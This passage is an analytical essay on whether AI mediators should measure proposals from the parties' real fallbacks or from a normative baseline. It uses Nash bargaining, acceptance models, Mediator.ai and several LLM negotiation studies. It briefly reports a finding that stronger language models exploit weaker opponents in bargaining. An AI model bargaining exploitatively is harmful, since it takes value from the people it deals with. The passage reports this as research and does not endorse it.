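# The reference point for AI mediators: real alternatives to agreement or a normative baseline

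## What a mediator measures proposals against

In mediation, a third party helps two or more sides settle a dispute or arrange a deal, and each side remains free to refuse the agreement. Some mediators only carry messages and keep tempers down, while others suggest terms. The United Nations Convention on International Settlement Agreements Resulting from Mediation, which opened for signature in Singapore in August 2019 and covers cross-border commercial disputes, defines a mediator as a person "lacking the authority to impose a solution upon the parties". A United Nations lecture on the convention explains that in arbitration the third person imposes a decision, while in mediation the parties make the settlement themselves.

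An AI mediator is a system that proposes terms to two or more parties, who remain free to refuse them. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested one in live disputes. Each of 164 people played an online seller quarrelling with a buyer over a basketball jersey, a refund and two hostile reviews. A language model played every buyer. In 55 of the disputes another model, GPT-5, acted as mediator, with instructions to be neutral and to guide the two sides to a voluntary agreement. An untrained crowdworker mediated in 50, and nobody did in the other 59. The AI mediator suggested a trade-off, such as a refund in return for an updated review, at 38% of its opportunities to speak, while the human mediators did so at 7% of theirs. Sellers' messages were less angry, fearful or sad after the AI mediator stepped in, and the human mediators had no such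 effect. Disputes ended in a walk-away 47% of the time with the AI mediator, 58% with a human one and 54% with none, but differences this size could easily be chance in a sample this small.

A mediator also differs from an agent that bargains for one side, because it has no client whose gains count for more than the other party's. Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, built a one-sided agent to sell a used car. The agent aimed for $13,000, the midpoint between the seller's minimum of $12,500 and the buyer's maximum of $13,500, where each side gains $500. However, its training reward was negative when a deal left the seller short of that equal split and positive when a deal left the buyer short by the same amount.

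### Fallbacks, surplus and leverage

Anyone who proposes terms needs a baseline for measuring what each side gains from them. In most writing on negotiation, that baseline is what the party would actually get without a deal. Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton named it the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, in *Getting to Yes*. Economists call it an outside option, and the plainest word for it is *fallback*. Sebenius (2016), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, treats it as the answer to the question "as compared to what?", which can be asked about any possible deal.

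A fallback can be a lawsuit, a strike, another customer, or going without, and it may be a bad one. Sebenius rejects the complaint some negotiators make that they have no BATNA, since something always follows a refusal, even if it is jail or the loss of a kingdom. He also objects to the common habit of describing a fallback as whatever a party can get independently of the other side. A dockworkers' union and the shipping companies will probably still be dealing with each other after a round of talks fails, and what each can expect then depends on what the other does. One party's fallback may even depend on something it is keeping from the other.

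The *agreement zone* is the set of deals that leave every party at least as well off as its fallback would. In the car sale, the zone runs from $12,500 to $13,500. A deal must fall in the zone to be accepted, but it can still fail because people sometimes turn down a small gain. Shea and Yu allowed for this by assuming that a deal had to be worth at least $100 to the other side.

The *reference point* is the position from which a mediator measures each party's gain from a proposal. Bargaining theorists call it the disagreement point and write it as one payoff for each party. The *surplus* is what a deal yields beyond the sum of those payoffs, so a mediator who starts the car sale from the two limit prices has a surplus of $1,000 to divide. The reference point can be what would really follow a disagreement, as the theorists' name suggests, or it can be a *normative baseline*, which comes from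 a standard of fairness or right.

The choice of reference point matters most when one side has *leverage*, which Kirgis (2014), in *Bargaining with Consequences*, defines as "power rooted in consequences". More narrowly, a party has leverage when it would lose less than the other side if they failed to agree. Kirgis asks when using this power becomes coercion. A mediator faces a milder form of the problem, since a proposal can give the side with leverage better terms even if nobody makes a threat.

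### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben can earn 100 together. Without a deal, Ana gets 0 and Ben gets 40, but 25 of Ben's 40 comes from Ana's equipment, which he will not return. The equipment is worth 25 to either of them. Payoffs are in money, both are risk-neutral (each values a gamble at its average payout), and the 100 includes whatever the equipment contributes when they work together.

Ben has the leverage because if an even split falls through, Ana loses 50 and Ben loses 10.

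To make Ana and Ben gain equally, a mediator can use the *equal-gains split*, which gives each party its payoff at the reference point plus an equal share of the surplus. If the reference point is their real fallbacks, the surplus is 100 − (0 + 40) = 60, so each gains 30. Ana ends up with 30 and Ben with 70.

A second mediator thinks that two people who need each other to earn the 100 should halve it, so Ana gets 50 and Ben gets 50. This is also an equal-gains split, from a reference point of 0 for each.

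A third mediator accepts that fallbacks matter but will not count Ana's equipment toward Ben's. It uses *rights-corrected fallbacks*, meaning what each party would get without a deal if everyone respected each other's rights. Ana would have her equipment back and get 25, and Ben would get 15. The surplus is again 60, so Ana gets 55 and Ben gets 45 under the deal.

| Reference point | Ana starts at | Ben starts at | Surplus | Ana gets | Ben gets |
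| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real fallbacks | 0 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Equal division | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Rights-corrected fallbacks | 25 | 15 | 60 | 55 | 45 |

The arithmetic is the same in every row. If *a* and *b* are the reference payoffs of Ana and Ben, Ana gets

*a* + (100 − *a* − *b*)/2 = 50 + (*a* − *b*)/2.

The split therefore depends only on the gap between the two starting payoffs, and whoever starts ahead gets half that gap more than an even split. Ben's real fallback is 40 higher than Ana's, so she gets 20 less than an even split. With the correction for rights, she starts 10 ahead and gets 5 more. Crediting the equipment to Ana instead of Ben takes 25 off his starting payoff and adds 25 to hers. This changes the gap by 50 and moves 25 from Ben to Ana in the final deal. A mediator who starts from the real fallbacks therefore leaves Ben with the full value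 of the equipment, even though the deal never mentions it.

A more sophisticated bargaining formula would not avoid this. The best-known one, John Nash's, also gives 30 and 70 when money passes freely between two risk-neutral people and the mediator uses their real fallbacks as the disagreement point. Nearly all the difference between the three proposals comes from what the mediator puts into the formula.

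Wanting a deal doesn't help the mediator choose either. Ben refuses anything under 40 and Ana anything under 0, so the agreement zone contains every division that gives Ana between 0 and 60, including those that give her 30, 50 and 55. The total is 100 in each case, so a mediator who cares only about maximizing the total also has no reason to prefer one of them.

In real disputes the total often varies with the terms, so a mediator who pursues a large total can also determine how it is divided without meaning to. Hale and Gratch scored each deal by the weight each side had placed on the issues it won. Their buyer put 57 points out of 100 on getting a refund and 16 on having the seller's review taken down. The average seller put about 39 on avoiding a refund and 30 on having the buyer's review taken down. If both reviews come down and nobody apologises, a full refund gives the buyer 73 points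 and the seller 30, a total of 103. Half a refund gives the buyer 44.5 and the seller just under 50, a total of about 94. A mediator who wanted the highest total would propose the full refund, even though half a refund comes closer to giving both sides equal gains over walking away.

In that experiment, walking away scored zero for both sides and earned neither a bonus. Because neither side had a better fallback than the other, the results don't show how an AI mediator would treat someone like Ben with a fallback worth 40.

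### A limit and a starting point

A mediator can use Ben's fallback of 40 in two ways. As a limit, it is the payoff below which Ben refuses, so a mediator who wants an agreement has to respect it. As a starting point, it is the amount the mediator credits to Ben before sharing out the rest. A mediator who proposes 50 and 50 accepts the limit but rejects the starting point.

Changing the fallback shows how the two jobs differ. If Ben's alternative improves from 40 to 45, the equal-gains split from the real fallbacks moves to 27.5 for Ana and 72.5 for Ben. Equal division still gives each of them 50, which is better for Ben than 45. If his alternative improves to 60, equal division falls outside the agreement zone. A mediator who wants to stay as close to equality as Ben will allow then proposes 40 for Ana and 60 for Ben, while the equal-gains split would give them 20 and 80.

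Economists met the same distinction when predicting what bargainers do. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) criticised the practice of "naively" using outside options as the disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula. From their analysis of strategic bargaining, they predicted that an outside option would affect the deal only if a bargainer would otherwise take it. This prediction did well against the conventional one in their experiment.

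*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out the reasoning in a model where two players take turns making offers. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by a factor δ, a little below 1. A player who has just refused an offer may leave for good and take the outside option. If neither has a strong outside option, the player who offers first gets 1/(1 + δ) of the total and the other gets δ/(1 + δ). With δ at 0.98, that is about 50.5 and 49.5 out of 100, and the shares approach equality as the rounds get shorter. Suppose Ana makes the first offer and Ben can get 40 elsewhere. He can threaten to leave, but Ana knows he would get nearly 10 less by leaving, so she has no reason to offer him more. If he could get 60 elsewhere, the threat would be real, and Ana would have to offer him 60 but no more.

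This result, which economists call the outside option principle, is sensitive to details. The same chapter mentions a version in which a player can leave right after the other side refuses an offer. Several outcomes are then possible, including some in which the other side believes the player's threat to leave if an offer is refused. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, studied a seller facing two buyers who value the good at 100 and 40. The principle predicts a price of about 50, because selling to the second buyer for 40 would be worse for the seller. Abreu and Manea found that if the players are very patient, rational play can also lead to any price from 50 to 100.

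The predicted deal also depends on when Ben collects his 40. In the alternating-offers model, endless haggling leaves both players with nothing, and the outside option pays only once somebody leaves. Suppose instead that Ben keeps earning from his own business and Ana's equipment during the talks, while Ana earns nothing. Delay then hurts her far more than him, and if those earnings amount to 40 over the long run, the predicted deal moves back towards 30 for Ana and 70 for Ben. So even someone who only wants to forecast the deal has to find out whether the fallback pays during the talks or only after somebody leaves.

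In any case, forecasting an agreement is different from recommending it. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein write that their theory has "only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement is, or to how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. The even split in their model comes from the parties' equal patience, not from a principle of equality. With a fallback of 60, Ben would get 60 whether or not he had any right to the equipment that gave him that fallback.

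### The right reference point and the right to choose it

The right reference point for Ana and Ben depends on whether Ben's better alternative should earn him more, whether two people who need each other should share equally, and whether his hold on Ana's equipment should count. Who is entitled to choose the reference point is a separate question of authority. Someone may think 55 and 45 is the fairest deal and still deny that a software company should build that judgement into a product. Someone else may think mediators should normally start from the real fallbacks, but that Ana and Ben are free to tell theirs to start from equal shares.

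Whoever designs the system currently makes much of this choice. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), AI mediators work on simulated disputes in five stages. Before the bargaining starts, each must draft a proposal listing the points of contention, the legal bases and a solution. Ana's ownership of the equipment would presumably come up at that stage. Hale and Gratch did not give their mediator this task. They gave it a list of reasons to step in, including personal attacks, deadlock and demands that the other side could not possibly meet. They also told it to be neutral, but all three proposals to Ana and Ben could pass as neutral.

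The effect of a designer's choice is easiest to see where nobody bargains. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, treat training a single predictive model for several groups as if the groups were bargaining over its accuracy. The designers choose the disagreement point, a simple baseline predictor such as one that always guesses the average. One method of fair training measures from this baseline, while another measures from the best result each group could have had by itself. When Han and colleagues predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their ages, a method that measured losses from each group's best result gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement over the baseline and left white workers worse off than with the baseline. A method that measured each group's gain from the baseline, as a share of the gain possible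 for that group, gave both groups 57%.

Unlike the workers in that data, who could not reject the model, Ana can reject a proposal. That right separates a mediator from an arbitrator, but it gives her no say over the starting point. If the mediator measures gains from the real fallbacks and offers her 30, refusing leaves her with 0 and Ben with her equipment.

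## How AI mediators come to reproduce leverage

A designer can build a mediator that offers Ana 30 without deciding that Ben deserves something for keeping her equipment. One way is to program in the standard formula of bargaining theory, which takes each party's fallback as an input. Another is to train a model on how people respond to proposals and have it search for the one both sides are most likely to accept. Such a model can arrive at 30 and 70 even if nobody specifies what Ben would get without a deal.

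### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If *x* and *y* are the values that Ana and Ben place on a deal, and *a* and *b* are their payoffs at the disagreement point, the mediator looks for the deal with the largest value of

(*x* − *a*) × (*y* − *b*),

leaving out any deal that puts either party below the disagreement point.

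With real fallbacks of 0 and 40, a deal that gives Ana *x* leaves Ben with a gain of 60 − *x*, so the product of their gains is *x*(60 − *x*). This is 900 if Ana gets 30, 500 if she gets 50 and 275 if she gets 55. The two gains add up to 60, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so Nash's solution matches the equal-gains split here.

Nash showed that only this formula meets four conditions. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a test of language models haggling over a price, lists them as symmetry, Pareto efficiency, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Symmetry means that parties in identical positions get identical payoffs. Pareto efficiency rules out a deal if another would be better for one party and no worse for the other. Scale invariance means that the result is the same whether the mediator measures Ana's payoffs in dollars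 or cents. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing deals other than the selected one does not change the result.

None of these conditions concerns where the disagreement point came from, so Ben's 40 would count just as much if he had earned all of it with his own tools.

The split of 30 and 70 depends on both parties being risk-neutral. Suppose instead that Ana is cautious, because each extra unit of money is worth less to her than the one before, and that she values a payment of *x* at √*x*. The product √*x* × (60 − *x*) is largest when *x* is 20, so Ben gets 80. People with little money often have the most to fear from a failed deal. If that makes them cautious, Nash's formula reduces their share for their caution as well as for their poor fallback.

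According to *Rational Bargaining* (2026), applied economists commonly assume that real bargains, such as wage deals between firms and unions, follow Nash's solution or a generalization of it. The paper objects to using the solution as a rule for arbitrators. If two people want the same indivisible item, giving it to either one leaves the other with no gain, so the product of their gains is zero. A coin flip gives each an even chance of getting the item, so the product of their expected gains is positive. Nash's solution therefore selects the coin flip, even though it would select neither of the flip's possible outcomes. *Rational Bargaining* treats this as a failure of rationality. The objection has force in disputes over a house or a pet, but it doesn't address whose equipment produces Ben's 40.

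### Models that predict acceptance

An *acceptance model* is a model trained on human responses that predicts how likely a person is to accept a proposal. A simple version uses the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Let the chance that Ana accepts *x*, and the chance that Ben accepts *y*, be

*p*(Ana) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*/10)) and *p*(Ben) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*y* − 40)/10)).

Each person has a 50% chance of accepting an offer equal to their fallback. The scale of 10 sets how quickly that chance rises as the offer improves. An offer 10 above the fallback has a 73% chance of acceptance, and an offer 30 above it has a 95% chance. If Ana and Ben decide independently, the chance that both accept is the product of their two probabilities.

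| Ana gets | Ben gets | Chance Ana accepts | Chance Ben accepts | Chance both accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 70 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 55 | 45 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

No other division gives a higher joint probability of acceptance than 30 for Ana and 70 for Ben. The logarithm of the joint probability is the sum of the logarithms of their individual probabilities. For a logistic probability *p* with a scale of 10, the logarithm rises at a rate of (1 − *p*)/10 per unit of money. Moving one small unit from Ben to Ana therefore adds (1 − *p*(Ana))/10 to the sum and subtracts (1 − *p*(Ben))/10. The mediator can improve the proposal until these two amounts match, which happens when Ana and Ben are equally likely to accept. Because their curves have the same shape, equal probabilities mean equal gains over their fallbacks. At 50 and 50, Ana is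 nearly certain to accept and Ben is wavering, so moving money from Ana to Ben raises the joint probability.

The arithmetic uses Ben's fallback of 40, but the trained model doesn't need it as an input. It could learn from past responses that people with their own customers and working equipment turn down about half of all offers near 40. It would learn the same about people who were using someone else's equipment, because they refuse for the same reason. The model only has to predict refusals, so their cause makes no difference.

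If each person's chance of accepting rose in direct proportion to their gain over the fallback, the chance that both accept would be Nash's product multiplied by a constant. The logistic curve is a different function, but it similarly makes both people more likely to accept when their gains are balanced, which explains the resemblance to Nash's formula.

The gains are equal only if the two curves have the same scale. If Ana's scale is 5 while Ben's stays at 10, the most acceptable division gives her about 22 and him 78. If her scale is 20, she gets about 35. When there is this much surplus to share, the mediator gives more of it to the person whose answer is harder to predict, because that person needs a bigger margin before a yes is nearly certain. When there is very little surplus, the effect reverses. Ana might have the smaller scale because she is short of money and even small sums change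 her answer. The mediator would then offer her less than an equal share of the surplus, although nobody programmed it to favour the richer party.

Thresholds can also come from sources other than fallbacks. Suppose Ana finds any offer much below 40 insulting and would rather leave with nothing. Her curve now has its midpoint at 40, like Ben's, and the proposal most likely to be accepted by both is 50 and 50. Its chance is only 0.53, but the chance at 30 and 70 is 0.26. A mediator that learns from acceptances starts from the point at which people actually refuse, so a widely shared norm against lopsided deals can cancel some leverage.

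People may also be especially willing to accept equal shares. *Information Bargaining* (2025) cites an analysis of a large dataset in which people accepted equal splits more often, and more quickly, than slightly unequal ones. A smooth logistic curve would miss this jump in acceptance. In the original example, Ben would have to accept an even split more than 91% of the time, instead of 73%, for it to be a better bet than a split of 30 and 70.

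If the training data contain only completed deals, the model can learn which terms were usual but not where anyone's threshold lies, because the data include no refusals. Imagine that half the people in Ben's position could get 40 elsewhere, half could get 60, and earlier mediators always proposed 50 each. Everyone who could get 60 elsewhere refused, so their cases are missing from the data. A model trained on the completed deals would also propose 50 each, even to people who will refuse it. If the earlier deals had come out of hard bargaining instead, the model would propose terms that reflect the leverage behind those deals, even for parties who don't have that leverage.

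Some records do include failed negotiations. Chicago Booth's *In a Heated Negotiation?* describes data on more than 80,000 mediated negotiations, both successful and failed, at six US used-car auction houses from 2006 to 2010. When a 90-second auction didn't produce a sale, the auction house named an intermediary to broker a deal between the seller and the highest bidder. The data include offers and counteroffers. Having the right mediator made a big difference to the chance of a deal. A company that trained an AI mediator on such data to raise that chance would also be training it to find out who is ready to walk away.

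### Mediator.ai

Mediator.ai is a commercial product that draws on both approaches. According to EarlyTerms' *Mediator AI* (2026), it launched on April 20, 2026, and its founder is Ian Clarke, who also created the peer-to-peer network Freenet. In *Show HN*, his announcement on the technology forum Hacker News under the username sanity, Clarke wrote that he had hired a mediator for a prenuptial agreement eight years earlier and had wanted a systematic way to get from the meetings to a final text. Nash's solution seemed to offer one, but it needs a utility function, a rule that turns any set of terms into a number for each party. Even experts struggle to write one for a complicated deal.

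Clarke's answer was to use language models, which he considers poor at estimating utilities directly but good at comparing two options. A model interviews each party about their preferences. The system then estimates how much each party would value a draft agreement by comparing it with other drafts. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the drafts and keeps the best ones, searches for an agreement that everyone is likely to accept.

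Comparisons between drafts alone don't provide the fallback utilities that Nash's formula needs. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into numbers, the chance that Ana prefers one draft to another is a logistic function of the difference between their utilities. Adding 1,000 to all her utilities leaves every difference unchanged, so the comparisons don't show which drafts are better for her than walking away. The system also needs comparisons between drafts and no deal. The chance that Ana prefers a draft to no deal then follows a logistic acceptance curve like the one above, with its midpoint at her fallback.

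An AI mediator can learn a party's fallbacks by interviewing them, just as it learns their other preferences. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built a system that prepares one party at a time for mediation, and tested it on 38 students facing a quarrel between roommates. Its estimates of what a student cared about had a typical error of 0.61, against 0.95 for professional mediators. A later version also asked people how likely they were to get what they wanted and what their backup plans were. The interview may also shift a party's threshold for agreement. In the first study, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI and less important after talking to a human mediator. The AI's messages contained affirming remarks about twice as often as the human mediators' messages did.

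When a commenter doubted that people in a bitter dispute want fairness, Clarke replied that the system does not try to impose fairness from outside. He said it looks for agreements that both parties prefer to their BATNAs, and should find a deal that leaves one party clearly ahead if the other side's preferences allow it. He also said the goal of Nash's solution is to maximize the chance that both parties agree. Nash's formula contains no probabilities, so this is true only under assumptions like those in the logistic example, but that goal suits a product whose users can reject any proposal.

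The website illustrated the system with two fictional partners in a bakery, Maya and Daniel. They had agreed to own it equally. A year and a half later, Maya wanted 70% because Daniel had taken another job. Daniel, whose wages had been paying the rent on their shared apartment, wanted to keep his half. The system proposed 60% for Maya and 40% for Daniel, with a way for Daniel to get back to half.

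Several Hacker News commenters took this for splitting the difference. One said that Daniel had kept making all the bakery's products and asked how the outcome was good for him. Clarke conceded that the presentation was poor and pointed to the rest of the package, which included a salary for management, a mutual waiver of claims over the first 18 months, and a clause letting one partner name a price at which the other would have to buy or sell.

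The same critic also wondered whether Maya could replace a baker more easily than Daniel could replace a business manager. The answer affects their fallbacks, so it could justify the proposal on Nash's terms. If ownership shares were all that mattered, an equal-gains split would give Maya 60% only if her fallback were worth 20 percentage points more of the business than Daniel's. But if the original agreement is legally binding and stays in force until both partners change it, Daniel's fallback is half the bakery, and giving up a tenth of the business leaves him worse off unless other terms make up for it. A mediator therefore has to know whether "no deal" means breaking up the partnership or carrying on under the old contract.

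Another commenter, vintermann, complained that the system seemed to have no notion of power. If one side doesn't care about something that matters deeply to the other, but can veto it, a Nash agreement won't be fair in the usual sense. Suppose Ana needs to cross Ben's land to do a job worth 60 to her, and her crossing costs him nothing. If he can refuse, she pays him 30 under an equal-gains split. Someone replied that Nash's solution already accounts for power, and that a person in the stronger position has no reason to use a mediator who will weaken it. In vintermann's view, mediators outside software sometimes have power of their own, including the power to bring the stronger side into negotiations and to reject exploitative terms.

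Another worry was that the more demanding user would always win. Scale invariance partly addresses this, since a party who calls every issue a million times more important multiplies every product by a million, which leaves the ranking of drafts unchanged. It does not prevent a party from gaining by overstating the value of their fallback, because that moves the point from which the formula measures gains.

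### Joint gains and earlier deals

An AI mediator can also look for extra value without a formula for sharing it. In the experiment on the basketball jersey dispute, Hale and Gratch let the mediators see how each side had spread its 100 points over the issues. They then calculated each dispute's *integrative potential* as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists of points. The score is 0 when the two sides have identical priorities and high when they care about different things. Given the priorities the experimenters fixed for the buyer, a seller who cared only about avoiding a refund would score about 0.08, and one who cared only about the buyer's review would score about 0.77.

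The AI mediator's advantage over the human ones grew with this potential. The relationship was statistically significant for the sellers' points (*p* = 0.04), just short of significant for the two sides' combined points (*p* = 0.056), and weaker still for the buyers' points (*p* = 0.16). The evidence that sellers gained is therefore better than the evidence that everyone did. Because walk-aways scored zero, the results mix the effect of better terms with the effect of reaching any agreement.

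Some systems do not represent the parties' fallbacks. Bergen and Kraus describe the Habermas Machine (2024), which helps groups find common ground on social and political questions by drafting group statements and ranking them by each member's predicted preferences. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, the mediator receives only the direction in which each party would most like to change the current proposal. When the parties are only dividing money, that direction is always "more for me", whether a party's fallback is 0 or 40. Such a mediator could not infer from the directions that Ben was the stronger party.

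Leverage can still persist in a deal the parties made before the mediator arrived. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had pairs of people bargain over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, after a pair reached a deal, the language model GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in private and proposed a revised agreement. The revision took effect only if both sides accepted it, so the first deal became the fallback.

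Both sides accepted the new terms in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 pairs and fell in the other two. The mediator mostly added terms that few people had thought to include, such as the timing of payment and the transfer of the domain. On a seven-point scale, participants who had the mediator rated their satisfaction at 5.64 on average, against 4.90 for those who kept their first deal. They also rated the agreement as fairer (5.55 against 4.84), though hardly any price had changed. Some of the difference could come from the attention they received, since nobody interviewed the comparison group.

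The design helps people speak openly. A buyer with an upcoming product launch will hide the deadline while the price is still open, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is settled, mentioning the deadline can lead to a faster transfer and can't make the buyer's deal worse. But the guarantee that makes it safe to speak openly also protects whatever advantage either side had in the first round. If Ana and Ben have already agreed on 30 and 70, and a mediator finds them another 10, an equal-gains split gives them 35 and 75. An equal division of the new total would give each of them 55, and Ben would turn it down because he already has 70.

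### Do language models respond to leverage?

A mediator with no formula or trained acceptance model depends on how its language model responds to a description of the parties. There is more evidence on models that bargain for one side than on models that mediate. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) had four small OpenAI models play both buyer and seller of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000. Human pairs in an earlier study with the same limits typically settled at $230,000.

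The experimenters then wrote six versions in which the buyer, the seller or both had a strong or weak bargaining position. The strong buyer was an investor with several similar houses available, while the weak buyer had small children, an impatient wife and no other leads. The strong seller was in no hurry, and the weak one wanted to sell up during a recession. If the models had responded to leverage, strong sellers should have got higher prices and strong buyers lower ones.

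| Median price with details of the house and area | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4.1-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong seller | $225,000 | $235,000 | $232,500 | $226,300 |
| Weak seller | $225,000 | $235,000 | $232,500 | $235,000 |
| Strong buyer | $225,000 | $235,000 | $230,000 | $235,000 |
| Weak buyer | $225,000 | $235,000 | $233,800 | $233,800 |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano stayed at opposite ends of the range, regardless of which party was stronger. With o4-mini, weak sellers did better than strong ones. Only GPT-4.1-mini moved in the expected direction, and only when the buyer's position changed. When the experimenters left out the details of the house and its neighbourhood, GPT-4.1-mini settled at $225,000 every time. Shah and colleagues conclude that the models ignored leverage.

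A better alternative would normally raise the lowest price a seller accepts, but the prompts kept that price at $225,000 in all six versions and described bargaining strength only in words. A mediator applying Nash's formula to the buyer's and seller's limits would propose $230,000 every time. The models' prices near either end of the range therefore fit both the formula and the stories poorly. The human results came only from the neutral version, so they don't show how far people would have adjusted to the others.

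*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in language models that were given information about the other side's preferences. The models represented those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but this did not reliably get them better deals. The opening offers largely determined the outcome. A mediator with the same weakness would favour whoever made the more extreme first demand, and Ana could do that as easily as Ben.

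More capable models appear to exploit an advantage more. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 games in which over 30 models allocated items, bargained over treaties or divided a public budget. Stronger models produced larger joint gains but also took more from weaker opponents. The change from fair to exploitative play fell within the range of current frontier models. The stronger models' advantage was skill, not a better fallback, so the result doesn't establish what a strong model would propose to Ana and Ben as a neutral third party.

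The scoring that developers use could push a model toward either reference point. *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, counts an outcome as acceptable only if it beats every party's BATNA, so any division inside Ana and Ben's agreement zone would pass. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, includes envy-freeness among its measures, meaning that neither party would prefer the other's share. When the parties are dividing money, only a 50-50 split passes.

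A direct test of a mediator would present Ana and Ben's case twice, changing only Ben's fallback, from 40 to 0. A mediator that equally splits the gains over the real fallbacks would offer Ana 30 in the first version and 50 in the second.

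## Arguments for taking the parties' real alternatives as given

A mediator that starts from the parties' real alternatives offers Ana 20 less than one that starts from equal shares. Defenders of the lower offer can argue that Ana consents to it, that she would have ended up with it anyway, or that a mediator that gave her more would be taking her side.

### Consent

The argument from consent runs like this:

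1. Ana and Ben are free to refuse any proposal. If either refuses, she gets 0 and he gets 40.
2. Each of them will therefore accept only a deal that is at least as good as that.
3. A deal that both accept, and that harms nobody else, needs no further justification.
4. So a mediator should measure their gains from 0 and 40.

The claim that an accepted deal needs no further justification is appealing because blocking the deal leaves both people with something they like less. Nicholas and Rai point out in *Are Efficient Bargaining Power Disparities Unfair?* that such a deal is hard to object to on grounds of efficiency, however unequal the two sides' power.

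But Ana and Ben would also both accept 50 each, so their consent doesn't single out 30 and 70. The argument for 30 and 70 needs a further premise, that the two gains should be equal. That is a claim about fairness, and someone who favours equal shares instead can appeal to consent just as well.

A deal can also look bad even though both sides accept it. In *Bargaining and Compromise*, Luban (1985) describes two people, Rich and Poor, who will receive $1,000 if they agree how to divide it. Rich offers $100 and threatens to walk away. Poor needs the money and accepts. Luban calls this "sheer economic bullying", although both are better off than without a deal. Neither gets any money without a deal, so a mediator that measured gains in dollars would propose $500 each. Rich's leverage comes from Poor's need. If the mediator measured satisfaction instead, Rich's offer could even look balanced,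 since, as Luban notes, $100 might satisfy Poor as much as $900 satisfies Rich.

Amartya Sen made a similar objection to Nash's solution in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), using the labour market as his example. Unemployed workers may agree to very low wages because they would otherwise go hungry. Suppose a day's work is worth 100 to an employer who could hire someone else for 10. The employer's fallback is then 90 and the worker's is 0. Nash's solution splits the surplus of 10 equally, so the worker is paid 5 for work worth 100. Sen argued that a solution can share the gains symmetrically and still leave workers exploited, because they had so little bargaining power to begin with.

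The worker is better off with 5 than with nothing, which is a good reason not to forbid the deal if no better one is available. But a mediator can choose among all the wages the employer would accept. At a wage of 9, the employer still gains 1 by hiring this worker, and the worker gets nearly twice as much.

Consent also raises a question about the fallbacks themselves, since Ana never agreed that Ben could keep her equipment. Nicholas and Rai studied gains made without consent in an experiment where one person offers another a share of a sum of money. If the other person refuses, the proposer still keeps a fixed part of the sum and the other person gets nothing. A larger fixed part gives the proposer more power. Nicholas and Rai count money taken without agreement as worth less than money shared by agreement, because treating the two as equivalent could justify slavery on grounds of efficiency.

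The researchers classed a power gap as unfair if offers were, on average, below the least that responders would accept, and if purely self-interested proposers offered less than the others did. Small gaps were both fair and efficient, while large ones were neither. They found no robust evidence of a gap that was efficient but unfair. This gives some support to relying on consent when power is moderately unequal, but none when the gap is large, because the stronger side then gets much of its money without anyone's consent.

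In *A Theory of Justice*, John Rawls (1999) rejects bargaining power as a basis for justice, writing that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". He compares such a rule to trial by combat, which settles whose claim prevails, but people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling claims by force and cunning. A principle of justice therefore has to rank claims by facts about people that don't depend on their social position or their ability to intimidate.

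### Luke and Matthew

Rawls was criticising Braithwaite (1955), which had tried to show that game theory could settle a moral problem between two neighbours. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet. The wall between their flats is thin, both are free only for the same hour each evening, and neither has a legal right to silence the other. The table shows how satisfied each man is with each kind of evening, in Braithwaite's units rescaled to whole numbers.

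| Evening | Luke | Matthew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only Luke plays | 35 | 12 |
| Only Matthew plays | 20 | 40 |
| Neither plays | 10 | 4 |
| Both play | 5 | 8 |

Comparing the two men's satisfaction requires a common unit, and this is the most disputed part of the method. To get one, Braithwaite considered two strategies for each man: a cautious one that protects him best and another that most limits his neighbour. He assumed that each man would benefit equally by switching from the cautious strategy to the other while his neighbour stayed cautious. Suppes (1958), in *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, admired the attempt but doubted that Braithwaite's geometric defence of this assumption would persuade the two musicians.

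Using this unit, Braithwaite divides the evenings so that both men gain equally compared with playing at the same time. If Matthew plays alone on a fraction *p* of the evenings and Luke plays alone on the rest, Luke gains 30 − 15*p* and Matthew gains 4 + 28*p*. These gains are equal when *p* is 26/43, so Matthew gets 26 evenings out of 43 and Luke gets 17.

Matthew gets the better deal because he minds the noise less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* explains that both men playing at once is Luke's worst outcome but not Matthew's, so Matthew can use the prospect of no agreement to press for better terms.

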